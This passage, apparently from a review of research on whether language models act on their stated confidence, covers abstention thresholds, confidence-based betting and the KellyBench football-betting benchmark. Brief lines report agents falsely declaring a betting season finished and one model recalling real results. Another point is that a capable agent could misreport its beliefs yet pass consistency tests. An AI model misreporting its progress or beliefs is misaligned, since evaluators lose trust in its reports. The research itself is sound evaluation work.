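Regret can be misleading by itself, as the results for four of the ten models show. The scores in this table are adjusted for the size of the penalty, and a model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Normalised regret | Score from its own decisions | Score with the threshold rule applied to its stated confidence |
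|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 94% | 0.025 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.084 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.159 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.368 | −0.69 | 0.00 |

Qwen had the lowest regret of the ten models and GPT-5-nano the highest, yet Qwen lost more points than GPT-5-nano. Qwen's decisions looked nearly right by its own estimates because its stated confidence was usually close to or above the threshold, but those estimates were far too high.

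*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a total of 12 versions saved at different stages of training. When the prompt set a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Abstention rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". An evaluator who saw only these two figures might conclude that the models had started applying the threshold.

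They had not. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised abstention, but with the line in place it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, and without the line by 5.5 points. Adding the line to a prompt with no scoring rule raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

Models that already abstain on more than 90% of questions have little room to abstain more. But Moon tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

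The models also did poorly on the monotonicity check. Without the added line, they made decisions that no fixed belief could justify on an average of 13.5% of questions, and for one version the share was 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise, and stating a threshold might change how sure a model is. With the line, the share was at most 7.6%, because the models declined nearly everything.

Moon also showed each model its own answer, a probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold increased their abstention by only about three points. A model may be able to compare two numbers in a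 prompt without using that ability when it answers questions.

### Studies in which models did respond

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on SimpleQA, with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. Stating the rule also improved their scores. The table shows average points per question when a wrong answer lost 1 point.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated |
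|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude also responded to an instruction never to abstain, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Its scores imply that it had declined about a third of the questions when the prompt stated no rule.

However, the models did not respond enough to the penalty. When it was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

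In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions under instructions to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and the threshold and the model's confidence affected the decision about equally strongly. But the model was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was about 46%.

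The study's causal evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity the researchers could change. They used activation steering to raise or lower its confidence while it was free to abstain. Its abstention rate was 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence between the possible answers and the option to abstain. Roughly a quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

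Gemma's response to stated thresholds depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it will under an ordinary prompt. The researchers also left a Llama model out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time when it was free to abstain.

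### Why the results differ

Model size is part of the explanation. The small models in Moon's study hardly responded to the threshold, while the much larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did. Moon also found that OLMo 2 32B, one of the largest models in the study, scored better at a threshold of 75% than it would have by always abstaining, which was not true of any of the 12 smaller versions.

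But the same model, GPT-4o, hardly reacted to a penalty of 8 in Wu and colleagues' test, yet abstained steadily more as the threshold rose in the causal study. The two tests used different questions and offered abstention in different ways. Wu and colleagues let the model reason first, then choose a letter to answer or refuse. The causal study asked for a single number, either one of the four possible answers or 5 to abstain. It also stated the threshold directly, so GPT-4o didn't have to work it out from a penalty, and it described abstaining as asking a better-informed model for advice. Moon's results make it plausible that these differences matter, although no study has tried both formats on GPT-4o with the same questions.

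The studies also measure different things. "Abstains more as the penalty rises" and "scores worse than always abstaining" can both be true of one model. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of 20 questions and 60% sure of another 80, and is right about as often as it expects. At a penalty of 9, it should answer only the first 20, for an expected total of

20 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 9) = +10 points.

Now suppose the model declines ten of the less certain questions at a low penalty and 30 at a penalty of 9. At the higher penalty, it still answers 50 of them with an expected loss of 3 points each, which brings its total to −140. A model can therefore respond to the threshold and still lose points, as Kalai and colleagues found with leading models. An evaluator should report the change in abstention separately from the score, just as the slope and level of a bettor's stakes need separate figures.

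Failing to adjust to the penalty hurts a model's score more when the questions are harder. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 95% of a set right loses little by answering everything, but one that gets 30% right loses an average of 6 points per question. All five studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may adjust better.

### Letting the agent choose its stake

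A decision to answer or abstain shows only whether the agent's confidence is above or below one threshold. An evaluator can learn more by letting the agent choose how much to bet on each answer. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, models bet an invented currency on their predictions, and they were more accurate when they bet more.

Agents that bet very differently can produce the same pattern. Suppose three agents each make many predictions, a third with a 60% chance of being right, a third with a 75% chance and a third with a 95% chance. Each agent bets a share of its bankroll at even money.

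| Agent | Stake at 60% | Stake at 75% | Stake at 95% | Typical growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-optimal | 20% | 50% | 90% | +24% |
| Timid | 1% | 2% | 3% | +1.3% |
| Reckless | 90% | 95% | 99% | −11% |

Accuracy rises with the stake in exactly the same way for all three agents. Any rule that gives larger stakes to more likely predictions produces this pattern, including one that eventually ruins the agent.

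The invented-currency results suggest that the models may have sized their bets wrongly. Their predictions were right 74% of the time for stakes of up to 1,000 units and 99% of the time for stakes of 40,000 or more. If the bets paid even money and the bankroll was the same each time, the growth-optimal stakes would be about 48% and 98% of the bankroll. The stakes in the second group should then have been about twice those in the first, but they were at least 40 times as large. An agent maximizing expected value would have staked the maximum on both groups.

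To judge stake size without a bankroll that carries over between bets, an evaluator can make the penalty rise faster than the reward. For example, let a stake of s points earn s if the answer is right and cost s²/10 if it is wrong. An agent that maximises expected points should then stake

s = 5p/(1 − p),

where p is its chance of being right. That comes to 7.5 points at 60%, 15 at 75% and 45 at 90%. Each probability now has one best stake, so the evaluator can measure how far the agent's stakes are from the ideal. It is best to do this for each model separately. In pooled results, accuracy could rise with the stake only because the more accurate models bet more.

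### Making models respond to the price

*Prompt chaining* splits the task into separate calls to the model. The model first answers the question, then states its confidence, and then decides whether to submit the answer based on that confidence and the payoffs. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, this raised the average score of Wu and colleagues' six models from −3.5 to −1.3. A single prompt that listed the same steps scored −3.4, so the improvement depended on the separate calls, which made the models more likely to calculate expected values. One model that didn't do this calculation gave its confidence as 95% but still rated the penalty of 8 too risky, although answering would have gained 0.55 points on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 8).

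Chaining doesn't correct a model's confidence. It raised GPT-4o's score from −3.2 to −0.1 at a penalty of 8, but only from −1.4 to −1.1 at a penalty of 4. GPT-4o probably tended to state a confidence between 80% and 89%, high enough to answer at the lower penalty but not at the higher one, though about half of its answers were wrong. Chaining also made the models too cautious when guessing was worthwhile. With 8 points for a right answer and 1 point off for a wrong one, their average GPQA score fell from 0.40 to 0.36, where 1 means every answer is right.

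Another remedy is to use a simple program to decide whether to submit the model's answer. The evaluator or developer asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and the program submits the answer only if the confidence is above the threshold. In RiskEval, this improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties (the last column of the table above shows four of them). But none scored above zero, which they could have scored by always abstaining, because their confidence was too poor a guide to which answers were right.

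To improve the confidence estimates, Moon first had the model judge in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, then adjusted the resulting probabilities to match how often such answers were right. Under the external rule, the 12 versions then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The external rule earned clearly more points at the 50% threshold, but its advantage at 75% and 90% was tiny or uncertain.

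The adjustment may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the rule let through too many answers and scored below always abstaining. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at 50%. Fitting the adjustment also requires questions with known answers. For OLMo 3 7B at a threshold of 75%, 100 such questions were too few to beat always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

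Kalai and colleagues used a check that doesn't need such questions. The model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. This raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tested. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The check requires a second answer and a comparison for every question.

These remedies can make a system safer, but they change what the test measures. If a program applies the threshold, a good result shows that the model's confidence is useful, but it doesn't show that the model would respond to the stakes on its own. An evaluator should therefore test the agent in the form people will use.

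Training could in principle teach the model to make the decision itself. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, not used in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. Its learned caution was also fragile. At a threshold of 75% it answered only 1% of questions, but when asked to keep its replies to a few words, it answered more than 90%.

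A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it almost never broke monotonicity. It still did no better than always abstaining at 75%, and asking for short replies again made it answer nearly everything. Training on two thresholds worked better for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above always abstaining at 75%, a threshold it had not trained on. Moon ran the four-threshold and Qwen experiments only once each, so neither result is firm.

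Other attempts at training have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that rewards models for following a confidence target in the prompt, and claims that they learn to adapt their decisions to it. It notes that an earlier method with the same aim failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model trained on many penalties responded weakly to them. Separate models each trained on one penalty did better, and beat an external threshold when the penalty was high, but such models can't adjust when the stakes change. To test whether a model has learned a general response, an evaluator should use thresholds and wordings that were not in its training examples.

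## Telling a wrong probability from a wrong decision

An agent that answers a question it should have declined may have been too sure of its answer, or it may have judged its chances well and then ignored them. Both errors produce the same score but need different remedies.

### A test in three conversations

To find out which problem an agent has, the evaluator can give it the same case in three separate conversations. In the first, the agent sees the evidence and the payoffs and makes its decision. In the second, it sees only the evidence and states a probability. The third repeats the first but also gives the agent the true probability, as in the known-odds version of the balloon task.

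If the agent's first decision was right for the probability it stated, and its third was right for the true probability, the error was in its estimate. If the agent still decides badly when it knows the true probability, its way of deciding is at fault.

The evaluator has to know the true probability, which is easy with coloured boxes and harder with real cases. For a patient, the evaluator can take many people with the same recorded characteristics and use the share who have the condition. For an agent's own chance of completing a task, the evaluator can run the task many times and use the share of runs that succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studies models' estimates of their own chance of success, including whether those estimates improve as a model works through a multi-step task.

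### Splitting the loss

Under the previous section's scoring rule, a stake of s points earns s if the answer is right and loses s²/10 if it is wrong. The best stake is 5p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, but the agent estimates the chance at 75% and stakes 20 points.

| Stake | Points | Expected result at the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
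| Best for the true probability | 7.5 | +2.25 |
| Best for the agent's own estimate | 15 | 0 |
| What the agent staked | 20 | −4 |

The agent does 6.25 points worse than it could have. Had it followed its own estimate, it would have lost only 2.25 of them, so that part is due to the estimate. The other 4 are due to the decision, because the agent staked 20 when its estimate called for 15. In general, if V is the expected result at the true probability,

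total loss = [V(best for true p) − V(best for estimate)] + [V(best for estimate) − V(actual)].

Only the second bracket can be negative. If the agent had stated 75% and staked 7.5, its two errors would have cancelled, leaving a total loss of zero. The policy consistency score in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* covers only the second kind of error, since it takes the stated confidence as given.

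The formula leaves out part of what happened in the third conversation, where the agent staked a third more than its estimate called for. If it does the same when it knows that the probability is 60%, it stakes 10 points and expects to gain 2, only 0.25 below the best possible result. Supplying the right probability therefore recovers 6 of the 6.25 points lost, while correcting only the staking recovers 4. These figures add up to more than the total loss because overstaking loses more points when the estimate is already too high. An evaluator should report both figures, averaged over many cases, to show how much each correction would help by itself.

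### Models that bet against their own estimates

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with a known probability, giving each model $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that put heads at either 25% or 75%. At 25%, a winning bet on heads earns a profit of three times the stake. A model that maximises expected value should bet the full $100, and one that maximises expected log wealth should bet $33.

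GPT-4o and the two Gemini models placed exactly the right bet in all four versions (two prices and two goals). GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small did so when the goal was expected value, but missed by $8 to $21 when the goal was log wealth. Llama always chose the right side but got the amount wrong. Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two versions.

The models then bet on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had to estimate the probabilities themselves. In one prompt, Pal and colleagues asked for the model's belief. In another, they gave it the market price and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model took the side favoured by its own estimate at most 79% of the time, and some models, including the GPT models, often took the other side in a majority of cases. When the goal was to maximise log wealth, betting nothing would have brought most models closer to the right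 bet for their own estimates.

Several models could work out the right bet when given a probability, but did not when using their own estimate. One possible reason is that the market price changed their estimates. But an agent that moves its estimate only part of the way towards the price should bet less rather than switch sides.

The models may also have backed the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. An agent that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it when the market price implies 80%, and an agent that bets on it has ignored the price. The coin toss could not have revealed this habit, because a fair coin has no likelier side. A coin with a known bias would be a better control.

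The models also may not have acted on the probabilities they stated. They bet on the same side under both goals about 90% of the time, so something fairly stable was guiding them. Pal and colleagues find it plausible that the usual ways of asking for a probability fail to elicit the one models act on, and also that models have no fixed probability to report.

### Why a stated probability may not be the one acted on

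A model states a probability as text, and training can change that text without changing how the model makes decisions. The stated probability may also reflect how firmly the model is committed to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, as Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

A model may also have better information than it reports. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) trained *probes*, simple statistical models that estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from a language model's internal activity. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's statements. Acting optimally on the probes' estimates would have improved the results in about 95% of games.

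That figure does not show that the models had the answers but did not use them, because Sobotka and colleagues trained the probes on the correct answers. Probes trained this way extract the most accurate information they can, whether or not the model uses it. Adding the recovered beliefs to the prompt made the models' actions match those beliefs more closely but did not consistently improve the models' results.

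A simpler reason is that a model may reach a different conclusion each time it reasons about a case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without settling on a probability. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

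This creates a problem for the three-conversation test. If the agent states 40% in one conversation and acts as if the probability were 60% in another, it may have followed its belief both times. The evaluator can reduce the problem by letting the agent reason once, copying that reasoning into two new conversations, and asking for a probability in one and a decision in the other. When Smolin and Wilder did this, the probabilities and decisions usually predicted each other better than when they came from different reasoning.

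### When a report counts as a belief

The loss calculation needs known payoffs, but an evaluator can test a stated probability without knowing what the agent values. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026; a different paper from the one on dropout risk in the first section) gives two conditions that a stated probability must meet to count as the agent's belief.

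The first is *sufficiency*, which means that once the evaluator knows the stated probability, the agent's action should reveal nothing more about the true outcome. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the agent is calibrated on this group. But suppose it diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 have it, compared with 10 of the other 60. The risk was 50% among the patients it diagnosed and 17% among the rest, so the agent had information that it left out when it stated 30% for everyone.

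The second condition is *monotonicity*. With two possible actions, the agent should not become less likely to diagnose the disease as the probability it states for the disease rises. With more than two, for example when it can also defer to a doctor, its choices must shift overall towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill.

Neither condition requires the agent to be perfectly rational. Yamin and colleagues allow its choices to be partly random, as long as it is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones. They prove that when both conditions hold, some agent of this kind could believe the stated probability and behave exactly the same way.

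Passing these tests is still weak evidence that an agent believes what it reports. An agent that states random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, and a capable agent that misreports on purpose could pass both tests. Failing is stronger evidence that the report differs from the agent's belief.

Yamin and colleagues applied them to four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations because stating the probability first might influence the decision.

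All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. The failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, where knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of 5% to 6%, compared with 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the failures. Nine combinations clearly met the monotonicity test, six were consistent with a weaker version in which choices need not change, and one, Llama on the fever task, failed it.

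Some of the sufficiency failures may come from the separate conversations. If an agent reasons again before it acts, its action reflects a second look at the evidence, which can add information even when the agent follows its belief both times. The size of the failure is therefore more informative than the fact that every model failed.

### One decision in three framings

Smolin and Wilder looked for a single belief that could explain many of a model's answers, instead of treating one stated probability as the belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model judged from US health survey data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify opponents with secret roles, and judged whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions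 in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

Each case had 16 outputs, each from a separate prompt. Three reported a probability: as a number, as a choice among five ranges, and as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. For one of these, the prompt gave no rule for deciding. The remaining 12 covered four decisions, each framed in three ways that should lead to the same choice.

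| Act if the probability is at least | Cost of failing to act when needed, if acting needlessly costs 1 | Points won by a bet that risks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |

The action-threshold formula gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + r), for an error cost of r and for a bet at r:1. A risk-neutral agent that screens a patient at a 33.3% threshold should therefore accept a 2:1 bet that the patient has the disease.

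The researchers then assumed that each model has a hidden degree of belief z about each case, somewhere between 0 and 1, and that all 16 outputs are noisy signs of it. They treated the stated number as scattered around z, which puts z on the scale of a probability. For each decision,

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z)),

where P is the chance that the model acts. The number β is positive and sets how sharply the model switches from holding back to acting. Together, α and β set the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to do either. For example, if β is 4 and the threshold is one third, α is about 2.8. The model then acts 94% of the time when z is 50% and 6% of the time when z is 20%.

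If a model has no consistent belief, no value of z will explain its answers. To test for a consistent belief, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and checked its predictions on others. They inferred z from the reported probabilities to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reported probabilities. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions. The weaker models were much less predictable.

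For the best models, the stated number alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This supports using the three-conversation test, at least with strong models, because one question captures most of what guides their decisions.

A stated number can predict decisions well even if the model uses the wrong threshold, so Smolin and Wilder also compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. Of the three models they charted, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all three framings. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B was furthest.

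The weaker models' thresholds also shifted with the framing, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action described another way. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify this, since a bet draws attention to the possibility of losing. But if that wording changes an agent's threshold, a test that presents the choice as a bet can't reliably show whether the agent will screen the right patients.

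The result for GPT-5.6 Terra is encouraging, but it covers only thresholds of one third or less, at which a model should often act on something unlikely. It may not carry over to the penalties in the previous section, which set thresholds of up to 99% and so can require a model to hold back even when it is probably right. The result also doesn't show that the model's beliefs about the patients were accurate, because z depends on the model's own stated probability.

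### When each decision leads to another

Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions. Two other studies compared belief and action at each step of a longer task, and both found a gap.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid. Over 3,194 steps, the researchers used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position.

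At each step, the researchers measured how much value the model's move lost compared with the best move for each position it might be in. They split this loss into two parts. The *belief-action gap* is the loss from not making the best single move for the model's estimated belief about its position. The rest is the loss from not knowing its position for certain. When the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, the total loss was 0.68, of which the gap made up 0.47. After reasoning, the total was 0.58 and the gap was 0.27.

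Reasoning evidently brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, although its beliefs about its position, as measured by the probes, were less precise afterwards. Unlike the split in the staking example, this one doesn't involve comparing the belief with the truth. An agent that is certain of the wrong position would, by its own beliefs, gain nothing from learning the right one, so its mistake doesn't appear in either part.

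The size of the gap is also uncertain. Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from its moves, but the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning and 29% before. Choosing among the four directions at random would give 25%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model valued. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in its way and walked into it anyway, which is a more direct sign of a problem.

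Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, used games with known payoffs, so they didn't have to guess at values. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games with hidden information, including two forms of poker and Liar's Dice. At every decision, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask the model what its opponent was hiding. They could then score the stated belief against the correct probabilities for an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy (one that can't be exploited), and score the action against the best response to the stated belief.

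The models did poorly both at estimating probabilities and at acting on their estimates. Their beliefs were on average further from the correct probabilities than those of a player who learns nothing from the opponent's moves. Their actions matched the best response to their own beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random play. In the games and against the opponents where a model's action usually changed with the situation, Qwen2.5 beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral Nemo by 17. OLMo 2 was 4 points below chance.

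An evaluator who reported only that OLMo often acted on its beliefs would have missed that it did no better than chance. Kingston and colleagues also caution that their two prompts differed. The belief prompt described an opponent who can't be exploited, but the action prompt didn't describe the opponent, so a model might reasonably have pictured a different one in each.

### How far the findings conflict

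These results contradict Smolin and Wilder less than they seem to, partly because the studies use different standards. Suppose an agent accepts a 2:1 bet only when it puts the chance of winning above 60%. Its choices are perfectly predictable from its belief, so it would look coherent in Smolin and Wilder's main test. But it gives up expected points each time it declines a bet when its estimate is between 33.3% and 60%, and Pal and colleagues would count each of those refusals as a departure from the agent's own estimate.

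The studies also differ in model strength. The grid study used a model with about 20 billion parameters and Kingston and colleagues used smaller ones, while the clearest evidence of coherence comes from GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study followed instructions poorly even on single decisions, so weakness could explain much of the gap. Pal and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the coin toss without error and, across the seven models, better calibration was only weakly associated with more consistent behaviour. Both of those models are now old, so the experiment is worth repeating with current ones.

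The number of decisions an agent makes may matter too, although it can't explain the results of Pal and colleagues, whose bets were also single decisions. In a kidney screening case, the prompt supplies the payoffs and the agent only has to apply them. In poker, the value of calling a bet depends on what both players will do later, so an agent can judge the opponent's card correctly and still misjudge the value of a call. Misjudging an action's value is a third source of error, which the split into estimate and decision counts as part of the decision. To isolate it, the evaluator can tell the agent the value of each available action and check whether it then chooses well.

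None of these studies establishes whether a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Terra acts in line with its beliefs over a long series of decisions, such as the football season in KellyBench, where each bet changes how much the agent has left to stake.

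## Betting a bankroll over many rounds

When an agent bets from a single bankroll, each result changes what it can stake next. An agent that loses half its money has to double the rest to recover, and one that loses everything can't bet again, however good the odds. In a betting market, the agent must also work out for itself whether a bet is favorable. The price implies a probability, and the agent should bet only if it has good reason to think that probability is wrong.

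### A coin with a known edge

People find it hard to manage a bankroll even when they know the edge. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The players, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, knew the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could stake any amount on either side and kept their final balance, up to a limit of $250. Players learned of the limit only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

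The growth-optimal bet is 20% of the bankroll on heads every time. In simulations, players who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% reached the limit about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players reached or came close to the limit (at least $200), and 28% went bust, ending with less than $2. The real players' average payout was $91, compared with just under $240 for the simulated players.

The average stake was 15% of the bankroll, which looks sensible and even slightly cautious, but individual stakes varied widely, and 18 people bet everything on a single flip. As in the box game, uneven stakes reduce growth even when their average is sensible.

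Some players raised their bets after losses to try to win the money back. Twenty-nine players bet on tails more than five times, although tails was always less likely and paid the same as heads. The limit makes 20% an imperfect standard, because a player with $240 gains nothing from winning more than $10, but it doesn't justify betting on tails.

### A season of football

In KellyBench, the agent isn't told what edge it has over the bookmakers, and it may not have one. Grady and colleagues ran five models through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, five times each. On each of about 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can write and run prediction code on three decades of match data before betting on the result or on whether there will be more than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny. After the matches,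 it receives the results and new player statistics.

The instructions are to maximise long-term growth. The reward for each matchday is log(bankroll after the bets / bankroll before them). These rewards add up to log(final bankroll / starting bankroll), so growth-optimal betting gives the highest expected total.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Log loss minus the market's |
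|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | +0.080 |

*Log loss* in the last column measures forecasting error. It is the average of −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened), so a positive difference means the model forecast worse than the market on the bets it placed.

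Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine runs the agent placed bets without a principled way of sizing them. In seven, it wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5, for example, wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly bet, but repeated errors in its tool calls kept the function from ever running. It then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton.

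That bet is weak evidence of Kimi's willingness to take risks. In 13 runs the agent failed at some point to use the betting tools correctly, and in eight it declared the season finished while matches remained. To find out why an agent was ruined, an evaluator therefore has to read the record of the run as well as the final balance.

### Why the bankrolls shrank

Let p\* be the true probability of an outcome, q the market's probability and p the agent's. If the odds are fair, each pound staked on an outcome returns 1/q pounds when it happens. Suppose the agent spreads its whole bankroll over the possible outcomes in proportion to its own probabilities, which at fair odds has the same effect as Kelly staking. Its bankroll is then multiplied by p/q for whichever outcome occurs. The expected growth in log wealth, summed over the outcomes, is

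Σ p\* ln(p/q) = Σ p\* ln(p\*/q) − Σ p\* ln(p\*/p).

The first sum on the right is the market's forecasting error and the second is the agent's. So the bankroll grows in the long run only if the agent's error is smaller than the market's.

Suppose an even-money bet has a 60% chance of winning, but the market puts it at 50%, an error of 0.020. An agent that puts the chance at 55% has an error of 0.005, and its bankroll typically grows by about 1.5% a round. An agent that puts it at 75% has an error of 0.054, and its bankroll typically shrinks by 3.3% a round. Although the second agent is right that the market's estimate is too low, it loses money because it stakes 50% of its bankroll when a 60% chance justifies only 20%.

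One of Claude's runs shows the same problem. On the opening day, its prediction model gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, at odds that implied 12.5%. The Kelly bet for a 40% chance at those odds is about 32% of the bankroll. Claude staked a quarter of that, as planned, and Burnley lost. The staking rule worked properly, but the probability used in it was bad. If the market was right, the best stake was zero. Claude later rebuilt its model to rely more on the market's probabilities and finished the season with close to its starting bankroll.

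The growth formula assumes that the agent's stakes follow its beliefs. When they don't, a shrinking bankroll can come from poor forecasts, poor staking or both, and the final balance doesn't show which. In KellyBench all five models forecast poorly, as the last column of the table shows, but their staking affected how much the poor forecasts cost. With full Kelly bets, a log loss 0.016 worse than the market's would cost roughly 1.6% of the bankroll per bet, or about 84% over the 115 bets that GPT-5.4 placed in an average run. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9%, presumably because it mostly staked small fixed percentages. In one run it found that its forecasts were no better than the market's and sensibly bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays.

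### How far the season can be trusted

The bookmakers' margin makes it much harder to profit. The odds in KellyBench imply probabilities that add up to about 105.3%, so an agent whose forecasts only match the market's loses around 5% of its stakes. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the Premier League is one of the most efficient betting markets. The odds date from just before kick-off, when bookmakers may know the line-ups and the agents don't. Losing money in these conditions is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, while betting heavily without an edge is stronger evidence.

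All 25 runs also cover the same matches, so an unusual season affects every one of them. Five runs are too few to measure the risk of rare disasters. Even if the runs were independent, an agent with a 45% chance of ruin in each would survive all five about one time in 20. GPT-5.4 could therefore still have a substantial risk of ruin, even though it never went broke in its five runs.

The season ended before the models' training did, so they may remember the results. In one run GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew City had beaten Burnley 3–0, then said it had to rely on its prediction model instead. Memory would have raised the returns, so it can't explain the losses, but it could make the test useless for an agent willing to use what it remembers. The five models are no longer the newest, and later ones may forecast or stake better. Testing them would be expensive, since one run of a model at GPT-5.4's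 level costs about $2,000.

### Confidence is not edge

The 2026 World Cup study avoided the memory problem because its matches had not yet taken place. But its agents carried nothing over from one match to the next, so the study tests how they size bets, not whether they can protect a bankroll.

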